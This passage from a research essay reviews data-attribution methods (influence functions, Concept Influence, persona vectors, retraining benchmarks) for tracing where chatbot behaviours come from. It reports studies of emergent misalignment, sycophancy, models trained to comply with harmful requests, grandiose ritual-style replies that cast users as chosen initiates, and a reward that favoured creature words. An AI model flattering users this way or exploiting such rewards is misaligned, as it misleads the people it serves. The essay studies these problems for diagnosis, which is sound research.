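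Grosse and colleagues concluded that the role-play came from imitating examples and descriptions in the training text, at a more abstract level than copying sentences. They saw this as weak evidence against the idea that the model was planning to achieve the character's goals. They couldn't rule out planning, because if the model had learned to plan from a very large number of texts, individual passages might not appear influential.

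There are other reasons for caution. The researchers treated passages as spurious if nearly all their influence came from a few tokens, and for some replies they showed a lower-ranked passage because it was more interesting. Crowdworkers who read the top results for seven replies did find most of those results relevant. The replies came from a larger model than any of the four analysed, and that model had been through post-training, while the analysis covered only pretraining. The analysis can therefore help explain why the assistant was able to give a reply, but not why it gave that reply instead of refusing.

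Tracing mystical replies in a similar way looks feasible for an open model. Liu, Zhou and colleagues report in *dattri-LLM* (2026) that they ran several attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four high-end processors. These were speed tests on 512 short passages, so searching a full corpus would take far more computing time.

A sample could be enough to compare clusters. Suppose the training text has a trillion tokens, about 40 million of them from the SCP wiki. A random sample of 2.5 billion tokens, the amount that Ruis and colleagues searched, would contain about 100,000 tokens from the wiki, or roughly 200 passages. Any particular SCP entry would probably be missing, but researchers could roughly estimate the wiki's average influence from those 200 passages and compare it with that of 200 passages from other horror fiction.

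## Attributing a trait instead of a single reply

A ritual-style reply about Molech mentions altars, blood and PDFs, so the documents with the most influence on it may be about those topics. We want to explain a more general tendency to treat the user as an initiate, which could also appear in replies about dreams or star signs. Measuring influence on a single reply doesn't separate documents that affect its topic from documents that affect this tendency.

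Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Concept Influence*. They fine-tuned a model on data that included extreme political opinions, then asked it about revenge. The model recommended a black-market weapon and also touched on identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions ranked groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food as the most influential for this reply. The problem may be smaller in very large models, since Grosse and colleagues traced replies from their 52-billion-parameter model to text on related themes.

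### Averaging over many judged replies

One solution is to trace many replies at once and give each a weight that depends on how strongly it shows the trait. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, did this for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, sampled ten replies to each of 44 test questions, and had another model score the replies. For each question, the gradient is roughly

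∇f = Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄) ∇ log p(replyᵢ | question)

where sᵢ is the misalignment score of reply i and s̄ is the average for that question. The weights add up to zero, so whatever all ten replies have in common, such as being in English, largely cancels out. With only two replies, this is the gradient of the log-probability difference between a ritual-style reply and a plain one, multiplied by a constant.

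After training on all the data, the model gave misaligned replies about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Each removal result is an average over 12 training runs. The effects are modest, but every example was bad advice, so the method was detecting differences among examples that look equally harmful. A standard harm classifier did worse, since removing the fifth it rated most harmful made no significant difference.

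Paulo and colleagues couldn't explain why some examples mattered more. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to rank higher, but the correlation was only moderate. The rankings also differed between models. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Scores from different models usually had a correlation of 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and sometimes a negative one for career and educational advice. A ranking from an open model could therefore be a poor guide to which examples mattered for ChatGPT.

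### Replacing the reply with a concept vector

Concept Influence, the method that Kowal and colleagues propose, measures influence on a concept vector instead. Let a(x, θ) be the activations at one layer when a model with parameters θ processes a test conversation x, and let v be the vector for a trait. The quantity to explain is how far the activations point in the direction of v:

f_v(x, θ) = v · a(x, θ)

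Putting this into the influence formula gives

influence of z on the trait = −∇f_v(x, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

A positive value means that extra weight on document z would push the activations towards the trait. The method still needs test conversations, for which the researchers used the replies that a judge had rated highest for the trait. But f_v doesn't depend directly on the probability of any word. A document that made "altar" more likely would have little influence unless it also moved the activations along v.

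This takes as much computation as an ordinary influence function, so Kowal and colleagues derive two cheaper scores. By the chain rule, the formula becomes

influence = −vᵀ J_x H⁻¹ J_zᵀ ∇ₐL(z)

where ∇ₐL(z) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, and the matrices J_x and J_z describe how the activations for x and z respond to the parameters. If we pretend that the three matrices in the middle multiply to the identity, only −v · ∇ₐL(z) is left. The negative gradient points in the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training text more likely. A rough way to estimate that direction is to compare the training answer with the answer the model would have written itself. The result is projection difference, a score from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025):

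projection difference = v · [a(prompt, training answer) − a(prompt, model's own answer)]

The vector filter drops the second term, so the model doesn't have to write an answer to each prompt:

vector filter = v · a(prompt, training answer)

Nothing guarantees that the missing matrices are close to the identity, so the case for these shortcuts rests on experiments. The two can also disagree, as in this example with invented numbers:

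| Training example | Training answer (vector filter) | Model's own answer | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist asks for a prophet's speech and gets one | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| A cyclist asks how to fix a puncture, and the answer calls them chosen | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The vector filter ranks the speech first, but training on it would probably change little because the model would already have written a similar speech. Training on the puncture answer, which is less grandiose, is much more likely to give the model a bad habit.

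The vector filter took 57 seconds to process 1,000 training examples, and projection difference took 142 seconds. Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, about the same as ordinary influence functions at 1,161. These last two figures exclude the considerable computation needed to approximate the Hessian. At these speeds, a million examples would take about 16 hours with the vector filter, 39 hours with projection difference and two weeks with Concept Influence.

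### What happened when the top-ranked data was gone

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with four fine-tuning sets: opinions, medical advice, computer code and school mathematics. Half of each set was benign, and the other half contained extreme opinions, dangerous advice, insecure code or wrong solutions. The researchers fine-tuned a model on each set, ranked the examples with each method, removed various fractions from the top or bottom of the ranking, and retrained. A judge then scored the models from 0 to 100 for two traits, "evil" and sycophancy.

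Removing the top-ranked examples generally lowered the trait score substantially. For Qwen and the evil trait, Concept Influence did best on all four sets. The scores that take less compute beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the bad examples resembled the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on mathematics. One of the wrong solutions doubles a number instead of halving it. That has little in common with an evil speech, so it isn't surprising that an evil vector wouldn't detect it.

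The ranking of the methods changed with the trait and the model. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference was best on opinions and medical advice. For Llama, the vector-based methods beat ordinary influence functions on both traits, although training on insecure code hadn't made Llama misaligned.

Training on a small part of the data could also have a larger effect than training on all of it. Qwen's evil score was about 1 after training on the full code set, but around 10 after training on a subset with high influence scores.

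The researchers also tried a real dataset, the English part of OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's score on a test of following instructions from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction score with an evil score of 0.8. This is encouraging, but both evil scores are low, so it is only weak evidence about a model with a serious problem. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports a similar success in preference training, where OLMo 2 7B learned to comply with some harmful requests that it previously refused. Removing the examples flagged by a probe (a simple classifier of activations) and retraining significantly reduced the behaviour.

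### Attribution by groups of documents

A list of influential examples doesn't explain what they have in common. Kowal and colleagues therefore group them with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that represents activations as combinations of a few features. An example belongs to a feature's group if the feature's activation exceeds 0.1, so one example can belong to many groups. Then

influence of a group = sum of the influence of every example in it

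For the reply about revenge, Concept Influence ranked groups about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality highest. Almost all of their influence came from the bad half of the data. The researchers also removed whole groups and retrained the model. This lowered the evil score more when they chose the groups by Concept Influence than by ordinary influence functions.

This could be very useful for grandiose replies, because the groups don't have to follow genres. If a model had a feature for promises of secret knowledge, grouping by that feature would put a cult scene from a Warhammer novel together with an advertisement for a meditation course, while sorting by web domain or topic would separate them.

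However, totals favour large groups. Suppose 1,000 ritual manuals have an average influence of 0.002 each, and 100,000 forum posts have an average of 0.0001. The totals are 2 for the manuals and 10 for the posts, but each manual has twenty times the influence of a post, so removing all the manuals would have the same effect as removing 20,000 posts. It makes sense to report both the total and the average. Both are accurate only if effects add up, which they don't when documents in different groups can substitute for each other.

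### Building a grandiosity vector

Nobody seems to have published a Concept Influence run with a grandiosity vector, or one that ranks the clusters of a pretraining corpus. The removal experiments above all used post-training data. But most of the necessary parts exist. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted the usual recipe for concept vectors to models that haven't been through post-training, and we could follow it for grandiosity:

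1. Choose a model with public training data, such as OLMo 3 7B, and write about 20 questions on both ordinary and mystical subjects.
2. Describe two characters, one who tells everyone that they have been chosen and one who answers plainly. The third person is useful because a model without post-training doesn't reliably follow instructions. For each question, have the model write what each character would say.
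3. Have a judge score the replies, and keep only those that are coherent and show the intended character.
4. Average the activations over each set of replies at one of the middle or later layers, then subtract: v = average for grandiose replies − average for plain replies.
5. Check on new conversations that the projection onto v rises and falls with the judged grandiosity score, and that adding v to the activations makes plain replies more grandiose.
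6. Take a random sample of passages from each source cluster, score them with the vector filter, and compare the averages.
7. Compute Concept Influence for a smaller sample from every cluster, including those with low scores, since the vector filter can miss important data.
8. Remove the leading clusters and retrain a small model.

Both characters have to answer the same questions so that the subject cancels out. A grandiose answer about Molech, for example, needs a plain answer about Molech to go with it. If the grandiose replies were all about gods and the plain ones all about bicycles, v would partly be a vector for religion, and every Bible commentary would score highly.

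As with influence scores, about 200 passages from each cluster would be enough for a rough comparison in step 6. Web pages don't come as prompts and answers, so projection difference would need a small change, such as treating the first half of each passage as the prompt and the second half as the answer.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide some justification for building the vector before post-training, even though the behaviour appears in a finished chatbot. They studied four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points in OLMo 3 7B's pretraining. They could extract usable vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining, and early vectors still steered the finished chatbot. But the vectors changed a lot, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. Evil reached full strength by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the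 end of pretraining. Grandiosity could develop early like evil or late like humour.

### Text that depicts grandeur

A high score from the vector filter means the model represents a passage as grandiose. A news report about a cult leader, a psychiatrist's case notes and a parody of a guru might all score highly without making a chatbot more likely to tell users they are chosen. The text that does cause the habit might be bland, such as marketing copy that congratulates the reader and offers a next step.

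The closest existing test is *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, in which Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for web text behind 23 sparse-autoencoder features. Each feature, when amplified, made one of four chat models misaligned. Two are close to our trait. "Megalomaniacal Declarations", in Gemma 2 9B, covers grand and often villainous claims to power or godhood, and led the model to write "One world, one people, all worshipping me". "Propagandistic Praise", in Llama 3.1 8B, covers exaggerated praise and grandiose titles.

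The researchers ranked a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus by each feature's average activation, much as a vector filter does. This took up to eight days for the largest model, Gemma 3 27B. Across the features, the top-ranked documents were mostly blog and opinion posts on political or moral subjects, and fan pages about fictional characters.

The researchers then fine-tuned the chat models on these documents. Training on a feature's top 1,000 documents made the feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, but it didn't make the models reliably misaligned. In a fuller test of three features, which didn't include the two grandiose ones, the researchers cleaned up the documents and gave each a suitable prompt. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a run where 32% of the answers were incoherent. When they instead trained the models on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini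 wrote, inspired by the same documents, the rate reached 10.4%, with less than 10% of answers incoherent. Questions and answers inspired by random documents produced a rate of 4.0% in the same chat model.

So the documents' subject matter contributed, but text that activated a feature wasn't enough to produce the behaviour. The mismatch between web pages and chat could explain this, since training a finished chatbot on raw web text tends to make it write like a web page. Fine-tuning on a document is also a different test from leaving it out of pretraining. Vetter and colleagues describe their attribution as correlational, and they don't know whether the four models ever trained on these particular documents.

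Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found an even clearer gap between the examples that show a habit and those that cause it. After they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples, it often told users that their feelings were valid, although only about 0.2% of the examples contained anything like that phrase. Removing the 10% of examples that ranked highest for the habit didn't reduce it, whether they ranked them with a probe, EK-FAC or a language model. Training on coding problems alone also brought out the habit, though less strongly. Rosser and Lee suspect that many such habits belong to an assistant character the model has already learned, and that almost any chat data can bring this character out. If grandiosity works the same way, removing grandiose examples from fine-tuning might achieve very little.

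A researcher could test a grandiosity vector for this weakness with pairs of passages, one promising the reader a secret destiny and the other quoting that promise in a sceptical news report. If both got similar scores, the vector filter would be detecting depictions of grandiosity even when the passage doesn't endorse them. Concept Influence should do somewhat better, because its gradient reflects what the model would learn from the passage. It could still flag the news report, since a model that learns to predict the quotation also learns to write such a promise.

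### Tracing a component of the model

We can also ask which data built the part of the model that represents or produces a trait. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) propose a version of the influence formula for a single component:

influence of z on the component = −∇ᵤf(θ)ᵀ Hᵤ⁻¹ ∇ᵤL(z, θ)

Here u is the component's parameters, f measures how well the component does its job, and the gradients and Hessian are taken with respect to u only. The researchers applied this mainly to induction heads, which help a model continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, an induction head makes "B" more likely. To compute f, they gave the model repeated sequences of random tokens and measured how strongly the head favoured the right continuation.

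They worked with four Pythia models of 14 million to 160 million parameters and traced the heads to data from the period of pretraining in which the heads formed. Deleting the most influential examples, at most 10% of the data, made the heads form later, and duplicating those examples made them form sooner. Random deletions and duplications had little effect. Many of the top examples were highly repetitive code or markup, and one was just "Aczg" over and over.

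However, the influential examples mostly affected how soon the heads appeared, and the deletions didn't prevent the heads from forming. All the models eventually reached similar scores, and in the smallest model the heads kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95% of the examples in the relevant period.

In principle, f could be the strength of a grandiosity feature. Chen and colleagues did some preliminary work on sparse-autoencoder features and looked at the top examples for OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but they didn't retrain those larger models. Trying this with grandiosity would require training long after the vector first appears. Otherwise, a cluster that only speeds up the vector's formation could look necessary for it.

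## How often attribution scores find the right data

An attribution method ranks whatever documents a researcher supplies, so some document always comes first, even if none of them affected the reply. A list of top-ranked pages for a Molech reply is therefore weak evidence until we know how often such lists are right. Researchers can measure this only when they already know which text influenced the reply, either because they trained a second model without that text or because they wrote it themselves.

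### Grammar and facts with a known source

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and trained one model on a full corpus and another on only the sentences without that property. If the first model got a test item right and the second got it wrong, they treated the removed sentences as the source of the correct answer and checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly.

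The models used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The tests covered four grammatical patterns and a benchmark of 7,731 facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The researchers kept only facts whose two entities appeared together at least ten times in the training text. They compared K-FAC (EK-FAC without its last correction), TrackStar and plain gradient similarity on a sample of 5 million sentences. They ranked each sentence by its influence on the right answer minus its influence on a wrong one. The table shows how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property, using the largest models and the best of the three methods.

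| What the model had to learn | Top-10 precision | BM25 on the same test |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | up to 86% | lower |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | up to 51% | about the same |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | up to 51% | lower |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, from a corpus of openly licensed text | up to 35% | lower |
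| Facts, from Wikipedia | up to 26% | lower |

All of these figures are far above chance. If 50 of the 5 million sentences stated a fact, a randomly chosen sentence would be one of them 0.001% of the time. But for everything except "there are", about half or more of the top ten lacked the property.

Many of the misses were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain a reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". The misses for facts are harder to defend. When K-FAC traced the Wikipedia model's answers, 66% of the top-ten sentences named only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% named both. About 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers blame a step that scales every gradient to the same length, so that in a very short text a single name gets a lot of weight. A picture caption that contains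 little except "Molech" could rank at the top for the same reason.

Removing the supporting sentences also lowered accuracy on facts less than one might expect, from 20.5% to 17.3% for the Wikipedia model and from 18.8% to 15.1% for the other. The full Wikipedia model answered correctly on about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its corpus supported. The filtered model got 261 of those wrong but answered correctly on roughly 160 that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing text about Warsaw stopped it from competing with Prague as the model's answer for the capital of the Czech Republic. Removing occult manuals could similarly stop some conversations from turning into rites but make others grandiose in a different way, so researchers should compare individual prompts as well as averages.

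These tests favoured influence functions in two ways. The researchers deliberately chose properties that seemed to depend on particular sentences, and they tested the rankings only on items that the second model got wrong. A habit of promising initiation may not depend on any particular set of sentences. On the other hand, each model was trained only once, so some items may have changed by chance, and no method could have found a source for those.

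### Repetition and look-alikes

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, created the relevant text instead. For their benchmark, CATT, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so the model could have learned the answers only from their documents. One task covered functions that always return the same word. The other covered rules for sorting objects into queues by a single attribute, such as whether a vehicle has stalled. The test questions used a format that didn't appear in the training documents.

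The researchers varied the number of documents per fact, N, from 1 to 50. They measured recall, the share of a fact's N documents that appeared among the N highest-ranked. With 50 facts, a random ranking would have a recall of 0.02.

For the functions, increasing the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50 reduced the recall of TRAK, a method based on compressed gradients, from about 0.9 to less than 0.1. EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and the other gradient methods never exceeded 0.35. The researchers then added an equal number of look-alikes, which copied the format of the test questions but described irrelevant functions. TRAK's recall dropped to nearly zero regardless of the number of documents per fact, and EK-FAC's fell too. For the sorting rules, no gradient method exceeded 0.32. BM25 did well throughout because the function names and attributes were distinctive words.

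Low scores for repeated documents are partly correct, because removing one of 50 documents that teach the same fact would change very little. But a document about the right function should still outrank one about a different function, and it often didn't.

Mystical text has the features that caused trouble here. The claim that the reader is chosen appears on thousands of pages in many different wordings. Similar-looking texts include encyclopedia entries on ritual, sermons against it and, since July 2025, news reports that quote ChatGPT's own invocations. BM25 would lose most of its advantage because no distinctive term, like a unique function name, marks the habit of initiating users.

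The sorting rules are probably the better comparison for ChatGPT's habit, because the answer depends on a combination of an object and an attribute. But each training document illustrated a specific rule. If ChatGPT's habit combines several genres, no single document contains the whole pattern, and it is unclear which one would count as the right document.

### Evidence diluted across a passage

Yu and colleagues found that the useful evidence in a document was usually in a few tokens, but the standard score averages over every token. Suppose that in a 300-token passage, five tokens score 6 and the rest average zero. The passage scores 0.1, so an irrelevant passage that averages 0.15 outranks it. If we average only the five highest-scoring tokens in each, the first passage scores 6 and the second might score 2.

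The usual training loss makes this worse. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Then

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log[p ÷ (1 − p)]

The expression on the right, −log[p ÷ (1 − p)], is the negative log-odds. The ordinary gradient is 80% as large as the gradient of the negative log-odds when p is 0.2, but only 1% as large when p is 0.99. So the words the model predicts best, which may be the ones that state the fact, contribute least to the score.

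This suggests using the negative log-odds as the loss when computing gradients, and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens. The researchers tested both fixes on a gradient dot product, with 50 documents per fact and look-alikes present. Recall was 0.01 with neither fix, 0.30 when only the averaging changed (to the ten highest-scoring tokens), 0.35 when only the loss changed, and 1.00 with both. Across six methods, the two fixes together raised average recall by 35 points (TrackStar) to 72 points (the dot product).

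They also tested the fixes by removing top-ranked documents from an existing fact-tracing benchmark and retraining. When they removed the most documents, the new loss increased TRAK's drop in accuracy from 8% to 40%. With both fixes, the drop grew from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for the dot product. Almost all of the increase came from the new loss, since keeping only the top ten tokens changed the drop by at most six points.

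The new loss seems worth trying on mystical replies, but choosing the top tokens is riskier. All the test questions had one-word answers, but a grandiose tone can run through a whole passage. Researchers would also have to choose how many tokens to keep without knowing the right sources. Yu and colleagues advise caution about using document scores to trace behaviours such as emergent misalignment.

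A study of toxic language is closer to our problem. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to trace toxicity in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. Matlin and colleagues explain that the scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and stray high-scoring tokens in harmless text.

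Coalson and colleagues got much better results when they subtracted the gradients for non-toxic replies and looked for dense groups of high-scoring tokens. Penalising those tokens during pretraining reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. A search for the sources of grandiosity could use the same method, subtracting the gradients for plain replies to the same prompts. Looking for dense groups would also avoid a weakness of top-token scoring, which could rank a news report highly because of one quoted sentence.

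### How well scores predict retraining

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested three influence methods in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, then checked whether the methods traced harmful replies to the harmful examples. For Llama 2, with 20 examples of each kind, the top-ranked example was harmful at least 92.5% of the time. With 20 harmful examples among 250, that fell to 7.3% for the best method, about the same as random guessing. Two of the methods traced instructions for insider trading to an explanation of linear regression.

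The researchers gave three explanations. The first is that damping can overwhelm the Hessian, which reduces the formula to little more than gradient similarity. The second is that the formula assumes fine-tuning has converged, which is hard to tell. The third, which they considered the most fundamental, is that changes in parameters don't track changes in behaviour. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but attacks succeeded 0.48% of the time after harmless fine-tuning and 90.95% of the time after harmful fine-tuning.

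The last argument is weak, because the influence formula uses the direction of the movement as well as its size. The study also didn't test EK-FAC. The study's preferred alternative, comparing the model's final-layer activations, found the harmful examples 97.7% of the time in the test where influence methods did worst. This technique performed poorly throughout CATT, so its earlier success may have depended on how much harmful requests resemble each other.

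A stricter test is whether the scores predict what happens after retraining. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times to measure the true effects of changing the data. The average rank correlations between predicted and true effects were:

| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run | 0.98 |
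| SOURCE, which approximates the run in segments | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | 0.18 |

This ranking is a problem for anyone searching a pretraining corpus, because MAGIC requires control of the training run and TrackStar, which scales best to large datasets, is the least accurate.

Methods that follow the training run can also go wrong because most of them assume plain gradient descent, while developers usually use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each parameter. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this and compared the estimates with the true effect of leaving one example out of one training step. For GPT-2, at the highest of three learning rates, the correction raised the rank correlation from 0.37 to 0.73. For Llama 3.2 1B, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.28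 at the highest learning rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest.

The remaining error grew with the learning rate and the number of training steps left. Pretraining takes a very large number of steps, so we expect such estimates to be least reliable for documents the model saw early.

### Different methods and different runs

The choice of method would matter less if several methods gave roughly the same ranking. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods formed four families, based on gradients, the model's activations, text embeddings and shared words.

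Rankings agreed moderately within a family of methods and very little between families. The correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The predictions were consistently more than 75% accurate only within a family. Between families, accuracy exceeded 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used embeddings.

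If BM25 ranked Warhammer text highest and EK-FAC ranked self-help text highest, that would be a normal result, and neither ranking would refute the other. Agreement between two gradient methods would be only weak confirmation, since they could share an error. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could choose the method that gives the answer they want. An investigator can guard against this by choosing the method and the clusters before looking at any scores.

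A single method can also give different scores when only chance details of training change. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and swapped the order of two images. One image had much more influence when it came early than when it came later. They propose defining influence as how easily we could tell models trained with the data from models trained without it, given the normal variation between runs. This network was tiny, and the language-model evidence is less alarming because Paulo and colleagues' scores for bad advice were fairly similar in two runs of the same model.

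Mystical replies may vary more than most between training runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models from different runs agree less reliably about rare words than common ones, and less about content words than function words. "Sigil" and "devourer" are rare content words. Larger models came to agree faster late in training, so this may be less of a problem for a model as large as ChatGPT.

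Attribution scores are somewhat more stable when they are added up by source. In *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which studied models that make predictions from tables of data, the stability of influence scores across runs and saved versions was 0.85 for individual training tasks and 0.91 for the processes that generated those tasks. Adding up scores this way also raised stability by 0.02 to 0.06 for three other methods. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that the contributions of broad domains in the Pythia language models followed much the same course in every run except one in which training failed.

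Sindlinger and colleagues' results also support using averages. In most of their comparisons, sentences with the property had a higher average influence than the rest, even where many of the top ten lacked it. Comparing source clusters should therefore be more reliable than reading a list of top pages.

However, averaging reduces only random error. Suppose the scores of individual passages have a standard deviation of 1, and the true average for occult manuals is 0.2 higher than for sermons. With 200 passages from each, the standard error of the difference is √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1, so we could probably detect it. But if sermons get an extra 0.3 because they share phrases with the reply, they will come out 0.1 ahead. Scoring 20,000 passages from each would cut the standard error to 0.01 but leave sermons ahead, so the wrong answer would look more certain.

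### Replies from defenders

Most of these tests used small models, and Grosse and colleagues' matches were more abstract for their largest model than for their smallest. Influence functions that seem to work poorly on GPT-2 might therefore find the sources of a tone or a persona in a much larger model. Sindlinger and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, since more training brought up more sentences related to reflexives that didn't contain one.

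This is a good reason to test larger models, but the same result may also reflect attribution errors. Top-10 precision for reflexives was much higher in models trained on less text, and the misses after more training could be either abstract matches or mistakes. With a grammatical pattern, we can inspect the sentences to judge which is more likely. But if the top match for a Molech reply were a motivational speech, it would be hard to tell an abstract match from a coincidence without removing such speeches from the training data and retraining.

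Another defence is that deletion is a poor test of whether a method has found important examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used influence functions to find fine-tuning examples that affected how often four open models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. But keeping the instructions and rewriting the responses to decline made the models decline more often, with a much larger effect than rewriting random examples. Rewriting the responses to encourage answering had the opposite effect.

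The scores had apparently identified good places to intervene, which is useful to a developer. But this doesn't show that the original responses caused the behaviour, because the models learned something new from the rewritten ones.

One of the most accurate methods, MAGIC, has also worked in a fairly large model. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly related to hazardous knowledge, and used MAGIC to score every token for its effect on biosecurity questions. Removing the top-scoring 10% of tokens and retraining raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when random tokens were removed. Dai and colleagues had similar success with a grammar ablation in small models.

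Influence functions also have a theoretical defence. Mlodozeniec and colleagues showed that they can also be derived as a limit of methods that follow the training run, without the standard derivation's unrealistic assumption about the shape of the loss. This makes it less surprising that influence functions sometimes work, but it doesn't remove the errors from approximating the Hessian.

### What a high score would justify

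Matlin and colleagues separate several claims that people tend to confuse, including claims about which data contributed, what explains the contribution, and whether changing the data would help. Each needs its own evidence. An influence score is relevant only to the first, and only for the change that its formula describes.

If occult manuals had the highest average influence on a varied set of ritual-style replies, but not on plain replies to the same prompts, it would be reasonable to treat them as a leading candidate to remove before retraining the model. The case would be stronger if the result held in several training runs and with an attribution method from another family, and if sermons and news reports on the same subjects scored much lower.

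The same result wouldn't justify saying that occult manuals caused the replies, since another cluster might produce the same effect without them, or the score might come from shared vocabulary. If the manuals had 40% of the total influence, we also couldn't conclude that they were responsible for 40% of the behaviour, because the sum of document scores is not the effect of the group, as Matlin and colleagues note.

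A cluster with a low score may still have influenced the replies. In CATT, documents that had certainly taught the model a fact often ranked below documents that hadn't, especially when many of them taught the same fact. If self-help writing scored low, it could be irrelevant, or it could be so common and repetitive that no single page stands out. It would still make sense to include it in at least one removal experiment.

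## Whether the behaviour comes from pretraining or from later training

Even a perfect ranking of pretraining documents could miss the main cause of the Molech replies, because it would leave out everything OpenAI did to the model after pretraining. There are two broad explanations for the replies. One is that pretraining on enough occult manuals and fantasy fiction gives a model both the mystical vocabulary and the tendency to use it, and post-training fails to suppress that tendency. The other is that the model gets only the vocabulary from pretraining, and post-training creates the tendency by rewarding replies that are warm, agreeable, playful or hard to stop reading.

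If the behaviour comes from pretraining, removing the text that causes it should help, however the developer trains the model later. If it comes from post-training, the same pretrained model could become either a sober chatbot or a grandiose one, and changing the rewards might be enough to prevent the behaviour.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found the cause of a much less serious habit: its models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but the habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI checked which conversations contained it.

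ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one of the options was "Nerdy", whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, that makes goblins

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

times as common in Nerdy as elsewhere. OpenAI reasoned that a habit from the internet at large would have been spread more evenly.

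These figures alone don't show that training was responsible. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk about fantasy games more than other people do, and an instruction to be playful might bring out goblins in any model. OpenAI therefore audited the rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. For each dataset, the quantity of interest is

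uplift = average reward with a creature word − average reward without one

In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned creatures than to outputs that didn't. We would expect about half if the reward had nothing to do with creatures. Users' interests can't explain the difference, because both sets of outputs were for the same tasks.

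OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the uplift. The reward may instead have favoured playful outputs in general, which happened to contain more goblins. That would have had much the same result, since reinforcement learning also reinforces words in a rewarded output that didn't contribute to the reward.

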